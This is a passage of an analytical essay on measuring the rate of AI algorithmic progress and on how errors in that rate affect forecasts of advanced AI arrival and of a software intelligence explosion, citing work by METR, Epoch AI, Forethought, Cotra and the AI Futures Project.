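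According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12x by late 2026. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress might require a labour speedup of about 10x, and finds the match surprisingly good. The match is weak support, because Cotra also considers substantially more or less than 10x plausible, and the informal reports probably share the survey's problems.

Counting output isn't much more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Neither 8x nor 12x is a rate of algorithmic progress, so neither should be compared with "3x per year".

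### Why inside and outside figures might differ

There is little discrepancy to explain before late 2025, since Amodei's guess falls between the older public estimates and the newer ones. The past year is harder to explain because METR's findings could imply anything from familiar rates of progress to rates far above most public estimates.

Much of that gap probably exists because METR measured how quickly Anthropic's best models improved, while most public rates describe catch-up progress. The estimates also cover different periods. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues stops in 2023, and even Scher's data end in 2025, so neither could show an acceleration in 2026.

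Unpublished methods are a plausible second reason. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026 after years of little change, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from new methods rather than larger runs. Scale might also matter, since companies use their methods at around 10^26 FLOP, whereas the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17. If gains grow with compute, companies would see larger gains than the experiments did. There are no public data to test this at the scale companies use.

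Commercial interest is harder to assess because it can push in both directions. A company selling shares benefits from appearing to make rapid progress. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of capability progress, which gives the company a reason to prefer a figure below two. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement wasn't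 false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

Companies also choose which measures to publish. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss curve helps competitors, which makes a purely promotional motive less likely. Still, both companies released trends without the compute figures needed to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

### The figures that would settle most

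A few numbers would narrow the range more than another large collection of public models:

- The compute that a company's current recipe needs to match one of its older models, such as GPT-4's loss of 0.91, alongside the compute it originally used. This gives catch-up progress directly, without a scaling law. Repeating it for a benchmark score would include post-training.
- Training compute for each model on the published loss curves, with separate totals for post-training, teacher models and any earlier training the model builds on.
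- Losses on a shared set of recent text, plus a few smaller runs with the same recipe. The shared text would make companies comparable, and the smaller runs would show how loss falls with compute.
- Research compute for each quarter since 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how companies allocate compute and includes a snapshot. Tadepalli's argument needs a series over time.

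The first, a single ratio, would probably reveal the least. Competitors could learn from it how far a company's methods have come, but not what the methods are.

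## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Many forecasters estimate how much effective compute a milestone would require, then work out how long growing training budgets and better methods will take to supply it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, combines an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and computing costs.

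If the requirement is R times today's effective compute, physical training compute grows by a factor of c per year and the annual factor from better methods is a, then

years to arrival = ln R / (ln c + ln a)

The table shows the result when a milestone needs 1,000x more effective compute.

| Annual factor from better methods | Physical compute grows 4x a year | Grows 2x a year | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
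| 2x | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 3x | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 10x | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 50x | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |

Ho's 80% range for algorithmic progress is 2x to 50x a year. If compute grows 4x a year, the forecast date varies by only two years across that range, because compute alone would reach the requirement in five years even if methods never improved. If compute stops growing, the date varies by eight years. Near 3x, a 10% error in the rate moves the date by about five weeks if compute is growing and six months if it isn't.

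Compute growth could well slow down. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that renting chips takes almost no time, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and investments of around $300 billion require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Governments or companies could also slow growth deliberately.

The formula is a little too optimistic because it lets a new method improve the best model immediately, but the developer first has to train a model with that method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this step to their own forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

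### When errors in the rate cancel

A forecaster can also extend a capability trend directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, gives an example. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. A horizon of one working month is about eight doublings longer, so AI should reach it about 4.8 years after o1's release. This calculation doesn't depend on whether past doublings came from more compute or better methods.

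The earlier toy example with two laboratories shows when the split starts to matter. Scores rose by 15 points a year while budgets grew tenfold, but a regression could divide those points wrongly between compute and methods. Suppose a milestone is 45 points away:

| Points per year from compute and from methods | Budgets keep growing tenfold | Budgets grow 3.2x a year | Budgets frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
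| 14 and 1 | 3 years | 5.6 years | 45 years |
| 10 and 5 (true) | 3 years | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 6 and 9 | 3 years | 3.8 years | 5 years |

All three splits give the same date as long as budgets keep growing as before. If a regression overestimates the contribution of compute, it underestimates the contribution of methods, and the errors cancel. They stop cancelling once the forecaster assumes a different growth rate for compute.

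Errors can also cancel in forecasts that use effective compute. Suppose a study finds that effective compute grew 14x a year, with 4x from physical compute and 3.5x from better methods. If physical compute actually grew 5x, the factor for methods should have been 2.8x, but the product is still 14x.

An error in the estimated growth rate of effective compute can also cancel out if the forecaster sets the requirement by extending a trend. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings of the time horizon away, and horizons have doubled twice a year, so the trend reaches the milestone in five years. If effective compute has been growing 12x a year, the requirement is 12^5, or about 250,000 times today's level. If it has really been growing 40x a year, the requirement is 40^5, or about 100 million times today's level, and reaching it still takes five years.

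Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027* (later data suggested about 75%). Extending that pace would put the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected training compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they had to adjust the dates. Any such adjustment depends on how much compute and staff each contributed to past progress.

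Direct extrapolation also assumes that the trend measures something useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33x error would shift a forecast by five doublings, or three years at 218 days each. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean the doubling time is wrong too, and that affects a long-range forecast much more than a constant error does.

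### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI) from comparisons with biology, such as how much computation a human brain performs. A requirement set this way doesn't change with the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, so an error in the rate directly shifts the forecast date.

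Cotra considered the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, and an older survey of six areas of computing whose results seemed consistent with doubling times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than the one for image classifiers because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly, through methods developed for other tasks.

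Cotra's Bio Anchors report assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, or 1.3x. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate, but that algorithmic progress was actually 200% a year, or 3x. Over the five years to 2025, that difference compounds to a factor of 65. In the worked example, 1.3x gives arrival in 4.2 years if physical compute grows 4x a year, and in 26 years if physical compute is frozen. Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time thinking about algorithmic progress than about any of the other three main components.

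The 200% figure is less certain than that verdict implies. It matches the usual estimate for language models, which is based on how well they predict text, so it doesn't directly measure progress towards a transformative model. But even the low end of the 2024 study's interval, 1.8x, is well above 1.3x, so Cotra's assumption was probably too low.

The report's best-guess model gave a probability of about 46% that the required compute would be attainable by 2050, according to Hadshar, who compared the report with the results of a forecasting tournament. In her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, from August 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that she listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

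### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast allows compute growth to slow but never uses their own estimate of algorithmic progress (3.5x per year, with an interval of 1.9x to 37x). Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. They then assume that efficiency improves according to

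dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find (it isn't the scaling exponent from earlier sections), and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the log growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, both parts of effective compute then grow in proportion to the growth of that total. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, this gives

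future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

All the growth rates are in log units. The dates don't depend on the split between compute and algorithms, so the wide interval around 3.5x doesn't affect them. This holds only under the strong assumption that algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If extra compute helps less at larger scales, the delays are also longer, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

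The dates may be too late because they assume that horizons double about every seven months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated a current doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. A faster trend would also shorten the delays, since AI would pass more milestones before 2028.

In the worked example, suppose algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year and compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, which halves the growth rate in log units. If algorithmic progress continues at 3x a year, the time until arrival rises from 2.8 to 3.9 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the time doubles to 5.6 years. If research compute is held constant, the equation implies that yearly efficiency gains shrink towards zero.

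The assumption's main weakness is that it leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by adding staff to the equation. With staff numbers still growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but it depends on rough estimates for OpenAI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder slowdown, because companies would partly make up for scarce compute by investing more in algorithms. The proportional version also rules out the possibility that AI researchers keep progress going without more compute.

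If gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, freezing compute would also slow improvements in methods, even if experiments were unaffected. At the 3.5x per year that the earlier version of their results gave for growing budgets, a required 1,000x gain takes 5.5 years, compared with 10.8 years at the 1.9x per year for a fixed budget.

This correction may be too large for rates that companies measure themselves. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. A budget that grows 4x a year grows only about 1.4x in three months, so such a measurement would include little of the gain from growing scale. Companies' measurement practices are unpublished, and Davidson asks them to release the data.

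### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts with a simulation in which AI reaches milestones at certain levels of effective compute. One milestone is an Automated Coder, which a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A later milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would similarly replace the company's human researchers.

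| Update | Change in forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | Smaller research speedups from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, strong new models, a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier overall; Kokotajlo's median is November 2027 | Two new ways to set the requirement, and other changes to the model |
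| November 2026 | All authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had accelerated |

The first row comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A new estimate of how fast training became more efficient in the past was not the main reason for any of these updates.

Errors in that estimate also partly cancel in this model. The August version sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by separately extending trends in time horizons, in how much AI speeds up coding, and in revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues also describe a simpler calculation that doesn't use effective compute. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made coding 2x as fast, that the gain above 1x doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20x as fast. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain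 of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They take METR's figures to mean that AI produced a 1.7x speedup (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74x). Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%.

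They kept the model's existing distributions for all parameters, including the rate of algorithmic progress, and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the 1.7x. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The filter may favour some rates of algorithmic progress over others. To isolate that effect, one would have to repeat the exercise with the rate fixed.

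Several simpler extrapolations, which don't need the rate, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. So most of the change seems to have come from evidence of a recent acceleration rather than from a revised long-run average. The two are partly linked, because METR's findings also imply that methods are now improving faster than they used to.

People also disagreed about how surprising METR's evidence was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes, because the companies' statements had already pointed in the same direction.

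The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If Tadepalli is right that growing research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, an ordinary chip shortage could also delay the forecast dates.

### Using the rate in a forecast

A modeller should sample the rate from a distribution instead of choosing one value. On a logarithmic scale, Ho's 80% range is symmetrical around his guess of 10x, so a bell curve for ln a fits it well. The worked example with compute frozen then has a median arrival time of 3 years and an 80% interval of 1.8 to 10 years. In about 3% of draws, efficiency falls and the milestone never arrives. The average arrival time is therefore meaningless, so the modeller should report percentiles and the share of draws with no arrival.

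The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that setting every input to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of the simulations. Using median inputs therefore isn't a substitute for sampling.

The rate of algorithmic progress used in a forecast should also match what the milestone requires. If the milestone is a capability that no model has yet, using a rate for catch-up progress will probably make the forecast date too early.

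Drawing the rate of algorithmic progress and the growth of compute independently ignores two links between them. First, errors in the two estimates tend to offset each other, so the modeller should draw both from the same set of refits. Otherwise, some draws will combine high values for both and imply faster past progress than anyone observed. Second, slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress, because it means fewer experiments and smaller gains from scale. A simple way to include this effect is to lower the future rate by some fraction of the slowdown in compute, and sample that fraction between 0 (no effect) and 1 (the assumption Whitfill and colleagues make).

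The modeller should then report how much of the variance in arrival dates comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Suppose the 80% range is 100x to 10,000x for the requirement and 2x to 8x for yearly growth in physical compute, with Ho's range for algorithmic progress. If the three are independent, algorithmic progress accounts for very roughly 57% of the variance in the logarithm of the arrival time, the requirement for 33% and compute growth for 10%. If physical compute stops growing, the share from algorithmic progress rises to about 80%. If compute keeps growing but the requirement could be anywhere from 10x to 100,000x, the share falls to under 30%, and better measurements of algorithmic progress would not narrow the forecast much.

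In a larger simulation, the modeller can estimate this share by fixing the rate at several values, rerunning the simulation at each one while the other inputs vary, and measuring how much the variance falls on average. When inputs are correlated, there is no unique way to divide the variance between them, so it helps to publish the individual draws.

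## Forecasts of how fast AI would improve itself

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive mostly assume that human researchers develop better methods. If AI systems did this research instead, the rate of progress would depend on how good those systems were, and they would keep improving. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software provides more or smarter AI researchers to improve it further. Eth and Davidson assume a fixed stock of chips, since new chips and data centres take time to build. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating on those chips.

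The loop may also fade. Better software adds researchers, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the last.

### When progress speeds up

The returns to software research, r, measure which of these effects is stronger. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and if r is 0.5, it grows to 1.4 times its previous level.

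In the simplest model, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and nothing else limits research. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one, but twice as many researchers are doing the work. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, because the exponent is then negative, and more time if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

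| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19x | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 1x | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89x | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71x | 10 months |

A constant r above 1 would make software infinitely efficient in finite time, which is impossible. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden therefore let r fall to zero as software approaches its limits. They guess that these limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away when AI takes over the research. With the midpoint of 11, an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1, and progress stops accelerating, after efficiency has improved by a factor of about 70. If r starts at 2.4, this happens after efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.6 million.

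Even with r below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times faster as soon as AI replaces the researchers, and r only determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after that. In their simulations, there is about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress in that time.

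### Dividing one growth rate by another

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, then

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

with both rates in log units. If the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is 20% too high in log units, r is also 20% too high.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow 3x per year, which makes r exactly 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate the growth of research effort from OpenAI's records since late 2022. OpenAI's compute spending grew at a log rate of about 1.3 per year and its staff at about 0.85. Compute gets two thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so research effort grew at a log rate of 1.15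 per year. If algorithmic progress is 3x per year, r is about 0.95.

That r applies when researchers and compute for experiments grow together, but in a software intelligence explosion only the number of researchers grows. Ho and Whitfill cut r to a third for this case, under a standard economic assumption about how researchers and compute combine. The table applies their figures to 3x, to Ho's guess of 10x per year and to both ends of his 80% range.

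| Annual factor | r | r with compute for experiments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3x | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 10x | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50x | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Without the cut, r passes 1 when algorithmic progress reaches about 3.2x per year, compared with about 33x per year with the cut. If research can't keep progressing without more compute for experiments, no rate of algorithmic progress leads to an explosion.

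Raising the estimate of efficiency growth from 3x to 10x per year multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, if the estimate of research effort stays the same. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho says this change should raise estimates of r "several-fold", which sounds like more than 2.1. The annual factors differ by 3.3x, but r depends on their logarithms. Eth and Davidson had already assumed that efficiency doubles every six months, or 4x per year, so moving to 10x multiplies their estimate of r by only about 1.7.

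But the estimate of research effort may change too. Ho notes that progress may have sped up only recently, with the rise of post-training. To calculate r, a recent rate of progress should be divided by a recent growth rate of research effort, which may also have risen. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now also grows 10x per year, r is still 1.

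It is hard to say what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill also tried counting published papers, and got central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All three estimates are very uncertain, though the 90% interval for language models lies above 1. Counting only language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that Transformers took from computer vision. Counting only AI companies' staff and compute leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

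The formula also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that, given enough researchers, it would allow infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's topic page, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could delay an explosion even with millions of AI researchers.

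### Davidson's range

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and a probability of about 60% that it is above 1. They start from an estimate for image classifiers and adjust it in five steps:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers: training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers smarter, as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
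| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Small changes to these steps can move the final r across 1. To account for smarter researchers, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 lowers the final r to about 1.0. To account for fixed experimental compute, they cut the estimate by only a quarter. Using Ho and Whitfill's cut of two thirds instead lowers the final r to about 0.5.

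The adjustment for hardware scale is the most doubtful. Growing hardware lets researchers look for methods that nobody could test before, and a fixed stock of chips would end this. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, the ratio of Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month doubling time to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month one. They reason that the 16-month figure comes from a fixed capability level and so excludes gains from growing scale.

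This step in effect replaces Erdil and Besiroglu's rate with one based on six models. But the gap between the two studies probably has little to do with scale, since Erdil and Besiroglu also found fast progress at a fixed level close to AlexNet's. Without this step, the final r would be about 2.1.

Ho's figure of 10x per year already includes post-training, which Davidson and Houlden add separately in their third row. Multiplying their final r by 2.1 to adopt Ho's figure would therefore count post-training twice.

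### What a change in the rate does to the forecast

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, models an explosion in which AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and also become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. According to Tadepalli's summary, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one does, more than all the other parameters combined.

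Cunningham and colleagues use a different test, which includes how much more useful AI becomes for research as its capabilities improve. Progress sustains itself if

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per log unit of efficiency) > 1

For progress to be self-sustaining with r at 1 and 6.5 ECI points per log unit, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. The paper estimates the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Capabilities had risen by 16 ECI points since coding agents appeared, so the gain is about 9% per point. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, and concludes that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the feedback appears to be strengthening.

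If algorithmic progress were 10x per year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to 7%, which would reverse the conclusion. But that rate doesn't fit with the slope of 6.5. Together they imply that better methods would add 15 ECI points per year and compute growing 4x per year would add another 9, for a total of 24. Ivanov found that the best open models gained only about 13 points per year.

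For the total to be 13 points, the slope must be about 5.2 if algorithmic progress is 3x per year, and about 3.5 if it is 10x. The corresponding thresholds are 19% and 14%, both above 9%. A fit that overstates algorithmic progress because it understates the effect of compute therefore makes errors that partly offset each other here, as they do in forecasts of arrival dates. The errors may not offset each other if a forecaster takes the slope and the rate of algorithmic progress from separate studies.

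### If growing compute deserves some of the credit

The formula for r attributes all the measured growth in efficiency to research effort. Ho objects that some of this growth may have come from using more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that a few inventions became more valuable as compute budgets grew. If this effect explains much of past progress, adding researchers without adding compute would achieve less than r implies.

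An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows how large the mistake could be. Researchers usually assume that capability C depends on algorithmic quality A and training compute T through

C = A·T

and calculate A as C/T. As an extreme alternative, suppose that

C = min(A, T)·T

In this world, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 1,000 and T is 100. Capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000. If T doubles to 200 while A stays at 1,000, capability rises to 40,000. Someone using the first equation would calculate that A had risen from 100 to 200 and credit researchers with the improvement. If compute then stays at 200, capability stays at 40,000 no matter how many AI researchers are working.

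The actual effect is presumably milder. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms give a doubling time of about 13 months if budgets are fixed, compared with 7 months if they grow, which would multiply r by about 0.54. That would nearly cancel the increase from 3x to 10x, since 2.1 × 0.54 is about 1.1. Ho thinks the net effect is unclear, but considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into it.

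This correction should not be applied to every estimate of r. Davidson and Houlden's correction of 9/16, or about 0.56, already allows for fixed hardware scale and is almost the same size. Applying both would probably count much of the same effect twice.

Past dependence on scale also doesn't prove that future progress needs it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that work within it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives DeepSeek as an example of a company that reached frontier performance without frontier compute, partly because its hardware was limited. Ho, however, suspects that such methods are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already.

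According to Forethought's notes, scale dependence also makes the past a poorer guide, so forecasts based on it could be too high or too low. If an intelligence explosion began when companies could train with 10^32 FLOP, AI systems might find many methods that are useless at 10^27 FLOP.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent gains make estimates of r too high, but argued in November 2026 that the error is small for rates measured inside companies. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3x.

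To measure the gain for a world with fixed compute, the company should instead test the 2026 recipe at the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. This is about a quarter lower in log units, so r also falls by about a quarter. The correction is smaller if, as Davidson guesses, companies compare recipes every few months.

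This reply is convincing for the kind of figure it describes. If both recipes use Transformers, the Transformer's growing advantage over older networks can't inflate the comparison. But the reply is a weaker defense of published estimates of r, most of which rely on studies covering many years. Frequent comparisons can also miss the effect that Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for. For example, a company might find ten good methods soon after reaching a new scale, measure each one correctly at that scale, and then find few more if its budget stopped growing.

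METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this evidence against the most extreme compute bottlenecks, because training compute hadn't started growing faster. But the finding doesn't settle the question either, since it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

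### The measurements that would decide

To decide between Ho and Davidson, a company would need to test last year's recipe and this year's recipe at each year's budget. Suppose the new recipe saves 10x at this year's budget. If it saves 8x at last year's, r falls by only 10%, and Davidson is right that the correction is small. If it saves 3x, r falls by about half. The company should also report how often it makes such comparisons and whether the gains shrink when its largest training runs stop growing.

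The ratio depends just as much on the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. As an easier alternative to a formal experiment, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Ho and Whitfill think that theory and statistics on past models have yielded much of what they can, and that experiments would now add more. One experiment would vary algorithms and training data separately to see how much progress comes from data. If most of it does, an explosion might be less likely, though AI could also improve data by filtering it or building training environments. Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the useful methods they find. Scaling tests would then show whether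 methods found in small runs still work in large ones.

The scaling tests matter because existing data support opposite conclusions about whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. Ho and Whitfill cite an earlier analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in which they largely could if small experiments were informative. When Whitfill and Wu assumed instead that experiments had to grow with the largest models, extra researchers were of little use without more compute.

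A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that such experiments were feasible. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether a method works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have. The commenter suggested studying what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning continually. That would help predict when AI could take over the research, but it wouldn't show whether progress would then accelerate.
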